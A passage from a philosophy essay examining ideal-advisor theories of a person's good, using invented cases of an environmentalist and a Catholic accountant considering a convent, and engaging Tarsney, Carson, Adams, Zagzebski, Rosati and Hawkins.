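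That dilemma is not quite conclusive, because a quality can be required up to a point and still come in degrees beyond it. Everyone on a basketball team may be tall, for example, but some are taller than others. So the subjectivist could choose the simplest advisor from those simple enough to qualify. She would still have to explain why extra simplicity should count, and she might not like the result. The eco-terrorist may well have a simpler outlook than the biologist, because he puts one aim above everything else while the biologist balances several.

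Closeness to the actual self seems to fit subjectivism better than simplicity does, because Greenie's present concerns matter to her in a way that abstract simplicity does not. An advisor who resembles her would also feel less alien, and Greenie could more easily guess that advisor's advice. But there are several ways to measure closeness, and even a simple count of the values each advisor keeps can end in a tie. The biologist loses her close relationships by living on a remote island, while the banker ruins her health. If each keeps the rest, both retain five of Greenie's six values.

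An advisor who has dropped most of Greenie's values need not be a narrow person, so the hope of a richer advisor is not a good reason to favour closeness. Michael Smith, who developed the advice model of reasons, pointed out that people gain and lose desires when they try to make their desires fit together into a justifiable whole. An advisor who started from two of Greenie's values could therefore end up with many. And if we simply prefer a rich outlook to a single-minded one, we must justify that value to Greenie too.

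A more basic objection is that ranking the advisors by closeness confuses being similar to Greenie with being Greenie. Each advisor is Greenie as she would be with full information and no errors of reasoning, so none has a better claim to speak as her. This seems too quick to me. We consult an idealised Greenie rather than a well-informed stranger partly because her outlook develops from Greenie's own, and this may be truer of some advisors than of others. But the earlier difficulty remains, because idealisation was meant to correct the outlook that the closest advisor best preserves.

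### The stopping place that could always be better

A theorist might give up on neutral tie-breakers and instead describe a very careful procedure. For example, what is valuable for Greenie could be whatever ten copies of her would favour after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking each step of their reasoning. But the theorist would then need a reason not to use a hundred copies or a million years, or to add more copies to check the checkers. Greenie can't justify stopping by saying that she has run out of time or money, because the copies are imaginary. For any procedure she describes, she can describe a more thorough one and wonder whether it would have caught a mistake.

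If the copies had evidential authority, we could stop adding them once the extra accuracy was no longer worth the trouble. Suppose each copy judges correctly 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority of three is then right about 90 per cent of the time, and a majority of five about 94 per cent. Copies of the same person would probably share many errors, so the real gains would be smaller, but each addition would still help less than the last.

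A procedure with constitutive authority has no accuracy to improve, but it can still matter whether the theorist stops at ten copies or a hundred. Idealising subjectivists want to allow that people can be wrong about what is valuable for them, and they explain such mistakes as attitudes that the person would give up if she thought further. By that standard, the ten copies are mistaken if a hundred copies would reject their conclusion, and the hundred may be mistaken too. This explanation of mistakes makes idealisation attractive, but it also casts doubt on every finite stopping place unless longer procedures eventually all give the same answer.

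### Tarsney's regress of norms

Tarsney's *Metanormative Regress* discusses a similar problem for people who are uncertain about morality. Suppose a woman gives 40 per cent credence to a moral theory that permits only lying to a friend, and 30 per cent to each of two theories that permit only telling him the truth. Under one rule for handling such uncertainty, "My Favorite Theory", she should act on the theory she finds most probable, so she should lie. Under another, "My Favorite Option", she should do whatever is most likely to be permissible, so she should tell the truth, which has a 60 per cent chance of being permissible. If she is unsure which rule is correct, she seems to need a third-order rule to choose between them, and she may be unsure about that as well.

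Tarsney turns this into an argument against the view that norms bind only those who believe in them. Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. A person may rationally choose an option only if some true norm permits it and applies to her.
2. If norms bind only those who believe in them, a person who gives any credence to a rival norm that forbids the option needs a higher-order norm to license her choice.
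3. A reasonable person has at least a little doubt about the permissibility of every option, at every order.
4. So, on this view, a reasonable person may never rationally choose anything.

Since this is absurd, at least one norm must bind people whatever they believe about it. The argument concerns reasoners with unlimited computing power but no special insight into which norms are true. Tarsney thinks its conclusion also holds for ordinary people.

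One reply is that doubts at higher orders may eventually stop making a difference. Trammell has proved that they do under strong assumptions, including that each norm compromises between the norms below it. My Favorite Theory doesn't compromise in this way, so the proof doesn't cover anyone who takes that theory seriously. Andrew Sepielli replies instead that a person can act on a norm she isn't certain of if she feels no doubt at the time, much as a guitarist plays a familiar chord without wondering what the strings are. That ends the regress of procedure, but Sepielli concedes that it explains only how people manage to act, not how they can do so without being reckless.

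Tarsney's own solution is that one norm, the *enkratic principle*, binds people whether or not they believe it. The principle requires people to act in line with their beliefs about what they have reason to do. In the version Tarsney uses for the sake of argument, a person weights the value each moral theory assigns to an option by her credence in that theory, and chooses the option with the highest total.

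Tarsney uses a case due to Podgorski to argue that the norm that binds regardless should not be the true moral theory. A safe option is worth 0, and a gamble has two equally likely outcomes. One moral theory values the outcomes at 1 and −2, the other values them at −2 and 1, and the agent thinks each theory equally likely to be true. On either theory, the gamble's expected value is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−2) = −0.5, so she should take the safe option. But suppose she also knows that the gamble will produce whichever outcome the true theory values at 1. Then she is certain, correctly, that the gamble is better. The enkratic principle recommends the gamble, but a rule that ignores her moral uncertainty forbids it.

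Another of Tarsney's arguments applies more directly to ideal advisors. A general theory of rationality applies to everyone, including people who reject it. Likewise, any account of which advisor has authority over Greenie, whether "follow the calm meta-advisor" or "follow whichever advisor you like best", will apply to her even if she and her other advisors reject it. Idealising subjectivists will need at least one such principle, so they cannot object to a principle merely because it holds regardless of what Greenie thinks of it.

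But the enkratic principle cannot be the one they need. Suppose Greenie is 60 per cent confident that the banker has authority and 40 per cent confident that the biologist does. On a scale where keeping the house is worth 0, the banker values selling it at −1 and the biologist values selling it at 5. Selling then has an expected value of 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 5 = 1.4, so Greenie should sell. However, this calculation assumes that one of the two advisors has authority. If nothing makes one advisor's ranking correct, Greenie is 60 per cent confident in a claim that nothing makes true.

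## The religious believer's advisors

Judith, a thirty-five-year-old Catholic accountant, is deciding whether to leave her firm and enter an enclosed order of nuns. She can imagine three improved versions of herself whose advice she might want. One knows all the facts. Another has spent thirty years in prayer and the study of theology. The third is no longer influenced by her upbringing in a family that went to Mass every Sunday and had a great-aunt in a convent. All three are asked whether entering the order would be good for Judith.

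Judith is an invented example, but her choice resembles the one between a secular and a religious life that Rosati mentions at the start of her paper criticising full-information accounts. Rosati asks how we are to compare the loves, hates, pleasures and pains of the different people we would become. Whichever life Judith picks, she will come to value some of what it contains. Greenie's biologist and eco-terrorist agree on all the facts and still disagree about the bombing, but Judith's advisors may disagree about a question of fact, whether God exists. We might therefore hope that full information would settle more for Judith than it did for Greenie.

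### What full information would include

If God exists, the informed advisor knows this and knows whether God wants Judith in the convent. This can count as non-evaluative information as long as "God" means something like "the all-knowing creator of the universe". If "God" means "the perfectly good being", the advisor's knowledge includes a fact about what is good, which makes the account circular.

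An advisor could know what God wants without wanting it too. Judith's informed advisor has Judith's character, and Judith loves God, so the advisor would probably want Judith to do as God wishes. But on an idealising subjectivist's view, God's wishes bear on Judith's good only because she cares about them. The informed version of a man who resented God might know what God wanted and advise the opposite, and on Railton's account the opposite would then be good for him. Most believers would object that God's wishes bear on a person's good whether or not that person cares about them.

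Judith's advisor also differs from her in knowing that God exists, so the advisor no longer needs faith. Judith may think that trusting God without proof is a valuable part of a religious life. Her advisor could agree and want her to go on without proof, much as A+ wants A to enjoy a detective novel whose ending A+ already knows.

Now suppose God does not exist. Judith wants to enter the order so that she can serve God, and if that wish depends entirely on her false belief that he exists, she is like Williams's man with the bottle of petrol.

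Judith's wish to enter the convent may not depend entirely on that belief. She might also love the silence, the singing and the company of the sisters, and a rough test is to ask what she would still want if she lost her faith. The advisor is also thinking about the actual Judith, who does believe. The advisor might foresee that Judith will keep her faith for life and be happier in the convent than at the firm, and so want her to enter even though there is no God to serve. A theorist who dislikes this result has to add the condition that a person's good cannot rest on an illusion, which Railton's formula does not include.

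So knowing whether God exists would not be enough to determine the advice. Judith and a sceptical friend can still share a standard, since both may agree that she should do what her fully informed self would want. Judith expects that advisor to believe in God and her friend expects the advisor not to. One of them is wrong, but they can't find out which without settling whether God exists.

A more modestly idealised advisor would avoid this difficulty. Norlin notes that Rosati writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and knows the available information. Judith would probably keep her faith under those conditions, because many calm, well-read people share it. But an atheist colleague would probably keep his atheism too, so advisors of this kind would mostly share the convictions that each of them already holds.

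### Prayer and grace

"Judith after thirty years of daily prayer and theological study" is a descriptive specification that a sceptic could readily use, but it does not explain why thirty years of prayer should improve anyone's judgement. Judith would say that the years of prayer and study would purify her heart and open it to grace, which Christians understand as unearned help from God. "Purify" is plainly evaluative, but "grace" is harder to classify. If it means only a change that God causes in a person, then whether Judith has received it is a question of fact, though a sceptic will say that nobody ever has. But Judith counts the change as an improvement because she thinks that what God does is good. If by "grace" she means help in becoming better, she has described the advisor in evaluative terms.

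Harrison and Gayle, in *Self-Transformation and Spiritual Exemplars*, describe an ideal self in openly evaluative terms. Their "religious self" tries to become "a perfected version of herself", one who embodies her religion's vision of the divine as far as a human life can. A Christian might aspire to be Christ-like and a Mahayana Buddhist to become a bodhisattva. We could describe the advisor neutrally, as having whatever traits Judith's religion treats as perfect, as a sociologist might list them. But this method works equally well for every religion, so we would need a reason to consult the Christian Judith rather than the Buddhist one.

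Beaulieu's reply to Rosati might explain why Judith would care about the nun's advice. Judith hates being told what to do, but she would like to be obedient. If personal ideals belong to a person's motivation, as Beaulieu argues, the obedient nun is not a stranger to her, whereas the Buddhist probably is. However, this gives no reason to think that Judith's ideal is a good one.

Harrison and Gayle want to know how someone can make progress towards a self she cannot yet see. They are not trying to explain goodness in non-evaluative terms, so circularity is no objection to them. Judging one's own progress is difficult, just as an eye can see itself only in a reflection, which may distort it, and a person who merely thinks she is Christ-like is deceiving herself. They recommend imaginative reflection on exemplars, people who have reached the ideal or come close. Judith could visit her great-aunt,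 and she would probably learn more from that than from guessing about a woman who does not exist.

An exemplar is easier to know than a hypothetical advisor, but she is a different person from Judith. Solitude may have suited the great-aunt but might make Judith miserable. Someone also has to decide who counts as an exemplar. Judith's church will suggest nuns, and a humanist society might suggest a doctor who left the Church and spent her life in a refugee camp. Exemplars can guide a person who has already accepted an ideal, which is how Harrison and Gayle use them, but can't tell her which ideal to accept.

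Sceptics also worry that anyone who prays several times a day among believers for thirty years will probably end up a believer, whether or not God exists. The same person would probably have become a Buddhist after thirty years in a Buddhist monastery. Believers can reply that some things can be learned only by practice. Playing the cello for thirty years changes how a person hears music, and we do not dismiss a cellist's opinion of a performance just because her training made her care about phrasing. Both points seem right. Whether prayer is more like music practice or more like indoctrination depends largely on whether there is a God for it to make people sensitive to.

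### An advisor without an upbringing

The detached advisor looks more neutral than the others. De Cruz, in *Religious Disagreement*, asks what a reader would believe if she had grown up in Afghanistan, where 99 per cent of people are Muslim, or in Papua New Guinea, where 99 per cent are Christian. She would probably share the majority's belief. De Cruz thinks this should not worry an individual believer, though it does raise a problem about which religious hypotheses philosophers take seriously.

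The detached advisor is hard to describe. Someone with no upbringing would have no language and no attachments, and would hardly be a version of Judith. If we give her a different upbringing, we have to choose one. Atheist parents in Stockholm or Muslim parents in Kabul would have influenced her as much as her Catholic parents did. The description therefore fits many advisors, most of whom would have got some kind of religious outlook from their parents.

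We could instead let the advisor keep Judith's memories and change how she uses them. De Cruz discusses David Christensen's Independence principle, according to which a person deciding how much weight to give someone else's contrary belief should not rely on the reasoning behind her own. Suppose two diners split a bill, and one calculates that they owe 23 dollars each and the other 26. The first should not cite her own answer as evidence that her friend has miscalculated. Similarly, the detached advisor would not dismiss atheists on the ground that God exists.

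The diners can put their sums aside and still know a good deal about each other's arithmetic. Reliability is harder to judge in religion, because belief in God is bound up with a person's moral and political beliefs. De Cruz reports that Adam Elga and others doubt for this reason that we can identify equally reliable judges of religious questions. If Judith put aside everything her faith had shaped, she might have too little left to judge who is thoughtful about religion. An atheist who put aside everything connected with his atheism would have the same difficulty.

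It can also be reasonable to keep a belief and think less of the person who rejects it. De Cruz borrows an example from Jennifer Lackey in which a friend claims that two and two make five. We keep our belief and lower our opinion of his arithmetic. A confident believer may think that denying God is like this, and a confident atheist may think the same of belief. De Cruz thinks that other people's religious beliefs are evidence and that we should often revise our own because of them. She adds that this need not make us all agnostics, since we weigh evidence against different backgrounds. This is a sensible policy for Judith, but it does not produce an advisor who has no background.

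### How her faith affects the ranking

If Judith asks a meta-advisor to rank her advisors, she will choose a prayerful one, because she believes that prayer improves judgement. That meta-advisor will probably put the prayerful advisor first. A sceptic would choose a detached meta-advisor, who would probably put the detached advisor first. Both advisors are *self-endorsing*, meaning that each would choose herself as the advisor to follow. If Judith added a third level, with an advisor to choose the meta-advisor, she would again have to choose between a prayerful candidate and a detached one.

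Judith's faith can reasonably affect how she ranks her advisors if they have only evidential authority. Suppose that if God exists, the prayerful advisor judges questions like Judith's correctly 90 per cent of the time and the detached advisor 50 per cent. If God does not exist, the figures are 40 and 80 per cent. Judith is 90 per cent confident that God exists, so she should expect the prayerful advisor to be right 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 85 per cent of the time, and the detached advisor only 53 per cent. Her friend is 10 per cent confident that God exists, so he or she should expect the prayerful advisor to be right 45 per cent of the time and the detached advisor 77 per cent.

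Judith and her friend accept the same four figures and reason correctly, yet they rank the advisors in opposite orders. The order reverses at 50 per cent confidence that God exists. Neither can use the ranking to persuade the other, because it only reflects what each already believed. Judith also should not treat the prayerful advisor's belief in God as new support for her own if that advisor would have believed whether or not God exists.

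The calculation does not apply to constitutive advisors. Judith could still say that the prayerful advisor has authority because prayer matters to her. But then she is using her present attitudes to select the advisor who was supposed to correct them.

An unbeliever can dismiss an advisor in the same way. Martin is an engineer whose parents were atheists, and he prides himself on following an argument wherever it leads. Suppose that an improved version of Martin converts and wants him to become a monk. Martin will probably say that something went wrong with this person, who must have been lonely or charmed by an abbot. Judith might likewise say that a detached self who leaves the Church was proud, or that a bad priest had put her off. If Judith may discount an advisor for losing her faith, then Martin may also discount his advisor for converting.

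A sceptic could object that the cases differ because Judith got her beliefs from her family and Martin got his from the evidence. But Martin had a family too, and his improved self has thought about all the evidence that Martin has. A believer could object that if God exists, the converted Martin has learned the most important fact there is. That is true, but if God does not exist, Judith's sceptical self has learned the most important fact. Each objection assumes an answer to whether God exists, which is what Judith and Martin disagree about. If the facts permit conversion without requiring it, as in Shemmer's example, even knowing whether God exists would not show which of Martin's informed selves to follow.

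Judith and Martin could both adopt a rule of ignoring any advisor who gives up their deepest convictions. This would be fair to both of them, but then idealisation could correct only the beliefs they cared least about.

### A choice that changes the person who makes it

In *The Paradox of Empathy*, Paul explains why trying out the other life may be no better a way to decide than arguing about advisors. She counts becoming religious after a life of scepticism as a possible *transformative experience*, one that teaches a person what she could not have learned otherwise and changes what she cares about most. Seeing red for the first time does only the first of these. Paul describes a person as a chain of selves, in which such a change replaces the old self with a new one although the person survives. Judith is already religious, but the convent could transform her too. She does not know what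 decades of obedience are like, and as a nun she might stop caring about the things that now make her hesitate.

Chan (2016), in *Religious Experience, Voluntarist Reasons, and the Transformative Experience Puzzle*, reports that philosophers often reply to Paul that decision procedures are built to handle uncertainty. Judith can reduce her uncertainty by asking other women. Suppose she learns that eight out of ten women who entered the order are glad they did, and that eight out of ten who nearly entered are glad they stayed out. She now knows a good deal about both futures, but each group is judging by values that its own way of life helped to form. Unlike the woman in Bykvist's marriage case, Judith will probably prefer whichever life she chooses. That prospect is more comfortable, but it doesn't give her any more help in deciding.

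Paul is mainly concerned that even examining another outlook can change a person. Open-minded people try to understand unfamiliar beliefs from the inside, and Martin might do this by living beside monks, joining in their prayers and imagining what it is like to love God. This could change how he weighs evidence, perhaps in a way that is corrupt by his current standards. Refusing to go near the monastery looks closed-minded, but nobody thinks Ulysses was closed-minded for tying himself to the mast before he listened to the Sirens. Ulysses, however, knew that their song would derange him and that he would recover once his ship had passed. Martin does not know whether the monastery would derange or enlighten him, and he might never change back. Paul thinks this problem arises where there is no independent observer or agreed arbiter of the truth, and that it helps explain one kind of standoff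 between believers and sceptics.

Small steps may not be neutral either. Paul has worked on religious experience with the philosopher Michael Rea, and an article from the Templeton Foundation describes their suggestion that going to Mass with an open mind may lead to a radical experience of God, rather than follow from one. Catholic orders ask newcomers to live with the community for a trial period before they take permanent vows. This is sensible, and it will show Judith whether she can bear the early mornings, but living in a convent may also change how she judges whether the trial went well.

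An ideal advisor might know what both lives are like without having to choose one first, though Rosati doubts that anyone could fully appreciate both. Even if someone could, Judith would still have to say whether that advisor should compare the two lives by the accountant's values or the nun's.

### God as the final advisor

Judith may say that she never wanted advice from a version of herself. She wants to know what God wants, and she sees no need for anyone to check God's judgement.

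Firth likened his ideal observer to God, but the observer is disinterested, whereas Judith believes that the God she prays to loves her and may be calling her in particular. The observer also need not exist, because Firth's theory is about how such a being would react if there were one. Nor is God an idealised version of Judith, so if God's attitudes make things good for her, value still depends on attitudes, though not on her own.

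Thomas Carson developed a theory of this kind in his book *Value and the Good Life* (2000). Quinn (2002), in *Carson, Value and the Good Life*, sets out its final version. Suppose there is an all-knowing God who designed and created the universe and human beings for certain purposes, cares deeply about human beings, and is kind, sympathetic and unselfish. Then:

*It is correct for a person to have a preference if and only if God prefers that she have it.*

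Carson at first described God as "loving", but he came to think that any plausible idea of love presupposes ideas of good and bad. Since he denies that there are independent facts about value, he replaced "loving" with a descriptive specification. To care deeply about people is to regard them as a very important part of creation and to be concerned for them for their own sake. A God who is kind, sympathetic and unselfish is distressed by human suffering and pleased by human pleasure. Such a God is inclined to remove suffering and ordains it only for its effect on people.

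Kawall explains in a review of *Value and the Good Life* that, if no such God exists, the theory counts a preference as correct if all possible ideal observers would want the person to have it. If the observers disagree, her preference is correct if she would hold it from some viewpoint she could reach, and no superior viewpoint within her reach would reverse it. Judith and Martin could both accept this theory without agreeing about God, but they would still disagree about whether thirty years of prayer lead to a superior viewpoint.

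Kawall asks why God has to be kind. Carson added the condition to rule out an all-knowing but malicious deity. But if "kind" is purely descriptive, we can describe cruelty just as neutrally, and preferring the kind God to the cruel one seems to assume that suffering is bad. Carson can't reply that kindness is good independently of anyone's preferences. He could say that people care about kindness and would never accept a cruel God's preferences as their standard. That is surely true of most people, but then human attitudes help select the God whose preferences are supposed to correct those attitudes.

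Quinn raises a different problem. God might have two preferences that conflict. Perhaps God would like Judith to enter the order, but also wants people to have whatever preferences they reach by reasonably conscientious thought. Judith thinks it over conscientiously and prefers to stay at the firm. Her preference is correct, because God wants her to have it, but God would still rather she entered. Carson's theory does not settle which of God's preferences determines whether her choice is good or bad. Quinn's main example is Abraham. God commands him to kill his son Isaac but, Quinn supposes, prefers all along that Isaac should live.

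We might look for an answer in God's preferences about God's own preferences. Carson allows that God might have desires that God would rather not have and cannot control, and that in an all-knowing mind these higher-order preferences might go on without end. If so, the regress of advisors also arises within a single advisor. Many believers would deny that God's will could be weak or divided in this way, so they can reasonably reject the regress. But Quinn's problem does not depend on a divided will. A father playing chess with his daughter may, without any defect of will, want her to try her hardest to beat him and also want to win.

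Quinn concludes that applying Carson's theory would often require knowing a great deal about God's psychology, and he doubts that research into that psychology could be more than speculation. *Comparison of the Two Approaches*, on the Catholic website Paths of Love, contrasts two kinds of advice that Judith's own church offers about entering religious life. On the first, Judith should stay ready for anything and wait for God to choose, since God may turn away even someone who offers herself. On the second, she needs no special sign and may choose the vows herself. So two believers who agree that God has the final word may still disagree about whether Judith should hand in her notice.

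### The Euthyphro dilemma

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. We can similarly ask Judith whether God wants her to enter the order because that would be good for her, or whether it would be good for her because God wants it.

If God wants Judith to enter the convent because it is good for her, then God has evidential authority. God is like Ruth with a watch that is never wrong. Judith could not get better advice, and many believers are content with this answer. But something other than God's advice makes the convent good for her, and we still want to know what it is.

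If something is good because God wants it, then God has constitutive authority, and God's choice begins to look arbitrary. *The Euthyphro Dilemma, Part 6*, by a sceptical blogger at Secular Frontier, discusses four problems for the theory that God's commands make acts obligatory. The blogger considers two of them serious but not decisive, namely that obligations would be contingent and that God could have commanded terrible things. The two the blogger considers decisive are that God would have no reason to command one thing rather than another, and that commands by themselves give no one a reason to act. If a stranger on a bus orders Judith to become a nun, for example, the order gives her no reason to do it. In Secular Frontier's *The Euthyphro Dilemma, Part 2*, the blogger points out that defenders of the theory may not assume that God, unlike the stranger, is someone we always have reason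 to obey, since that would be to adopt a different theory.

Believers have answers to the charge of arbitrariness. *Divine Commands and Arbitrariness* (2008) offers a defence based on God's rationality and God's decision about what human nature would be like. A rational God who made creatures that feel pain and need company would take this into account when issuing commands. Such a God would not give Judith a sociable temperament and then, for no reason, order her into a life of silence. Carson (2012) argues in *Divine will/divine command moral theories and the problem of arbitrariness* that several theories survive the objection, including his own and two by Robert Adams.

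A sceptic can ask why God gave people this nature, and whether God had good reasons. But a reason need not be an obligation. Someone can have reasons for choosing a present for a friend without being obliged to buy one. God could likewise have had loving reasons to command kindness before anything was obligatory. So the objection is not decisive against a theory of obligation, provided that something other than God's commands explains why love and kindness are good.

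Adams explains this by appealing to God's nature. *Precis of Finite and Infinite Goods* (Adams 2002) describes an ethical framework organised around a transcendent Good, which Adams conceives as God, and its relation to the many finite goods people experience. Finite things are good by resembling God. God did not choose the divine nature, and so could not have made cruelty good by commanding it. Life in the convent would be good to the extent that it resembled God's goodness, perhaps in its patience and attention to others, and an honest accountant's life might resemble God's goodness too.

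Socrates's question also applies to God's nature. Is kindness good because God is kind, or is God good partly because God is kind? Defenders of views like Adams's sometimes compare God to the metal bar near Paris that defined the metre from 1889 to 1960. While the bar was the standard, there was no further measure by which it could be too short. They add that every explanation of value has to end somewhere, and that someone who thinks pain is bad simply because of how it feels offers no further explanation either.

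Sceptics reply that a slightly longer bar would have served just as well, whereas we would not accept just any powerful being's nature as the standard of goodness. This suggests that we already have some idea of goodness that God has to fit. The believer can accept that we have such an idea. People could recognise water, and reject things that merely looked like it, for thousands of years before chemists discovered that it was H₂O. Similarly, they might recognise goodness without knowing that it consists in resembling God.

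If Adams is right, the regress of advisors can end at something that does not depend on what any version of Judith would want, so she has to give up idealising subjectivism to end it this way. This solution also works only if God exists, and Martin will want to know what makes anything good if God does not exist.

### Deferring to a religious authority

In practice Judith would probably consult the abbess, her priest or her church's teaching. Linda Zagzebski defends this kind of deference in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). As Anderson explains, Zagzebski opposes the epistemic egoist, who thinks that she can gain reasons for belief only by relying on her own faculties. Zagzebski argues that it is rational to trust other people as well as oneself, and then that it is rational to believe things on their authority. She extends this to communities and to moral and religious authorities.

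She models her account on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. If the abbess is an authority for Judith, then the abbess's belief that Judith should enter the order replaces Judith's other reasons for and against believing it, rather than being added to them. If the abbess had believed the opposite, Judith would have had reason to believe the opposite. This can be a good policy, though it sounds servile. Suppose the abbess judges such cases correctly nine times out of ten, and Judith alone would be right six times. If Judith overrules the abbess whenever she feels strongly, she will probably replace more right answers with wrong ones than wrong answers with right ones.

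On Zagzebski's view, Judith's own conscientious judgement justifies her deference to the abbess. She must judge that she is more likely to form beliefs that survive her own conscientious reflection if she believes what the abbess believes. Zagzebski confirms in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (2017) that such reflection is central to the book.

This does leave Judith with a decision, but not the one she started with. A patient who chooses her surgeon does not decide where to cut, and it is often easier to tell who is reliable than to answer the question oneself. The sceptic will say that surgeons have a record of whether their patients recovered. An abbess has no comparable record of being right about what God wants. If we judge her by the nuns who stayed and were glad of it, we are relying on women whose values the convent shaped.

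The believer can answer that Judith has other evidence. Judith may see that the abbess is honest, reads people well, and has sent several eager young women home. Martin could see these things too. They give Judith good reason to trust the abbess about whether she would be happy in the convent, but rather less reason to trust her about God.

Zagzebski can also point out that everyone has to rely on their own judgement. Martin can't prove that his faculties are reliable without using them, and if he decides to believe only what he can check for himself, that decision is also his own conscientious judgement. So starting from the believer's own judgement is not a special defect of religious deference.

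But a person's reflection may change as the person does. Whether Judith enters the order and becomes a nun or remains an accountant, her belief that she chose rightly will probably survive her later reflection. She would have to know whose reflection counts, the nun's or the accountant's, before she could use survival as a test. If Zagzebski says that survival matters because it is a sign of truth, that is a good reason to reflect carefully and to choose the abbess with care, but it gives the abbess only evidential authority.

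## Stopping at the second level

Each meta-advisor so far is another hypothetical person, so Greenie can always ask why that person's ranking should matter to her. In *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996), Rosati proposed a second level that does not lead to a third: an idealised self's wishes count only if the person would care about them when thinking clearly in ordinary circumstances. Here a less informed Greenie decides whether a better informed one matters, whereas the earlier meta-advisors were all idealised.

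### Rosati's two tiers

*Internalism about a person's good* is roughly the view that something can be good in itself for a person only if she can care about it. *Internalism and Prudential Value* (Hawkins 2019) quotes Railton's reason for holding this view, that a good that could never engage the person would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good".

An internalist has to say under what conditions the person must be capable of caring. If only her present concerns counted, pineapple could not be good for the man who has never tasted it. If any conditions at all counted, almost everything would pass, since a good enough hypnotist could get Greenie to care about bottle tops. Rosati's *two-tier internalism* uses the person's own concerns to select the conditions. Slightly simplified, it says:

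*X can be good for A only if (1) under conditions C, A would care about X for her actual self, looking at her actual situation as someone about to enter it; and (2) C are conditions such that, under ordinary optimal conditions, A would care about what she would want for her actual self under C.*

The phrase "as someone about to enter it" comes from Railton, and it partly answers Shemmer's worry about an advisor who wants the actual self to suffer. An advisor who is about to live Greenie's life has a selfish reason not to want it to go badly, but this won't help if she doesn't mind suffering herself.

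The second tier answers Rosati's own complaint that a person may see no reason to care what an all-knowing advisor wants. Greenie only needs to care what her informed self would want, even if she doesn't see for herself why selling her house would be good, just as a patient can care what a specialist recommends without understanding the specialist's reasons. If she learned that her informed self favoured selling, she would have some motivation to sell.

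### Ordinary optimal conditions

These are conditions that people can normally reach and that are suitable for thinking about what to care about. Hawkins describes them as the conditions most of us are in most of the time. They exclude sleep, drunkenness, delusion, intense emotion and clinical depression, but do not require Greenie to know more than she could readily find out.

Rosati's case for stopping here depends on that modesty. We ask why Greenie should care about a fully informed self because no one has ever been such a person. But Greenie is often sober and rested, and that is when she would sensibly ask which advisor to trust. If she asked for a further check on her judgment in that state, she would have to use the same calm reflection to judge the check.

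This is a good answer to someone who doubts calm reflection in general, but people can also disagree about what distorts judgement. Suppose a woman decides at her father's funeral to give up her job and move closer to her mother, and a week later the plan seems excessive. Rosati's conditions favour the second opinion because the first came from intense emotion. But the woman might think that grief showed her what mattered and that routine has since dulled her sense of it. The conditions also don't pick out a single version of Greenie, since she could be calm after either her year of solitude or her year in the animal hospital.

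### Two advisors before one calm judge

Judith's choice suits the test fairly well, because her advisors are idealised in different ways. On a quiet Sunday she cares what she would want after thirty years of prayer. If she does not care at all what she would want without her upbringing, the detached advisor's wishes cannot make anything count as good for her.

But Judith may well care what both advisors want, since she can care what an advisor wants without ranking that advisor first. People often care what each of their parents wants, even when the parents disagree. If the prayerful advisor wants her in the convent and the detached advisor wants her at the firm, each option passes Rosati's test through a different advisor. This does not produce a contradiction like Greenie's, because Rosati states only a necessary condition, and an option can pass without being good for Judith. But since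 both options pass, the test leaves her without an answer.

A theorist could get an answer by strengthening the test, so that something is good for Judith if and only if the advisor she cares about most would want it for her. Rosati does not claim this much. Under the stronger test, a slight difference in how much Judith cared about two advisors could decide the course of her life, and that difference might last only a few days.

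Greenie's case is harder because her biologist and her eco-terrorist both have full information, and at the second level she judges only the conditions, not the different people she might become under them. When calm Greenie says that she cares what she would want if she knew everything, she has not said which of the two she means. She could describe the conditions more finely and accept full information acquired among biologists but not among eco-terrorists. But if she does this because she knows what the eco-terrorist would recommend, she is choosing her advisor based on the advice.

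### Hawkins's criticism

Hawkins agrees with Rosati that a person's good must be connected in some way to her psychology, but places the connection elsewhere. She distinguishes *realised* good, which a person has now, from *possible* good, which she would have if her life went a certain way. Her first example is Samia, a newspaper writer. Writing gives Samia no pleasure and leaves her depressed and drained. She sees no value in it and does it only to earn a living. It is hard to believe that writing is good in itself for her now.

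The simplest rule to draw from this is that something is good for a person at a time only if she responds positively to it at that time. Hawkins amends the rule twice. A woman can benefit from her marriage during an afternoon when she never thinks about it, so a continuing attachment is enough. And most theorists of well-being think that something can be good for a person who doesn't know about it. The amended rule is:

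*X is good in itself for S at a time only if, supposing S is aware of X, she responds positively to it then or has a continuing positive engagement with it; or, supposing she is unaware of X, she would have responded positively had she been aware of it.*

This constraint requires no ideal advisor. It depends only on a person's actual responses if she already knows about X, and otherwise on how she would respond if she were aware of X but unchanged in every other way. If the constraint is right, an account of realised good does not need Rosati's two tiers. They were meant to link a person indirectly to a good that does not appeal to her, and on Hawkins's view nothing that does not appeal to her is a realised good.

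The rule implies that if a man is too depressed to respond positively to anything, the love of the family looking after him is not good in itself for him while he is in that state. Hawkins accepts this. She doubts that depression is ever quite so complete, and she stresses that his family has strong reasons to persist, because treatment could give him back a life he would value. That explains why they should stay, but many people will still think that being loved is good for him even while he can't respond to it.

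An ideal advisor might seem more useful in the case of possible good. Hawkins imagines Martha, an artist with recurrent depression who suspects, correctly, that it improves her art. A drug would end the depression but make her less creative. It would also make healthy relationships and success in other work possible. Suppose the medicated life is the best one open to her. Even between depressions, Martha could know what that life would contain and how it would feel, and still not want to lead it, because she does not identify with the person who would lead it.

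Rosati's test would connect Martha to the medicated life if she cared what her ideal self wanted and her ideal self wanted her to take the drug. Hawkins argues that we cannot count on either. She doubts that any conditions a human being could occupy would reliably reveal what is good for that person, though she admits that few share this doubt. Even if such conditions exist, she argues, the test works only if everyone would accept their authority under ordinary optimal conditions, and people disagree about which conditions have authority. Some calm, sober people defer to judgements based on poor information or bad reasoning, and no one can easily talk them out of it. Internalism requires a necessary connection, so a single exception refutes it even if many people would accept the right conditions.

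The exception might be Maud, a religious ascetic whom Hawkins borrows from Guy Fletcher. Maud believes that pleasure comes from the devil. She is neither drunk nor delirious, and if we told her that a fully informed Maud would want her to enjoy herself, she might reply that knowing everything had corrupted that version of her. If full information is the only idealisation that counts, Maud's indifference to her informed self means that condition (2) fails for every X, so nothing can be good for her, not even relief from toothache.

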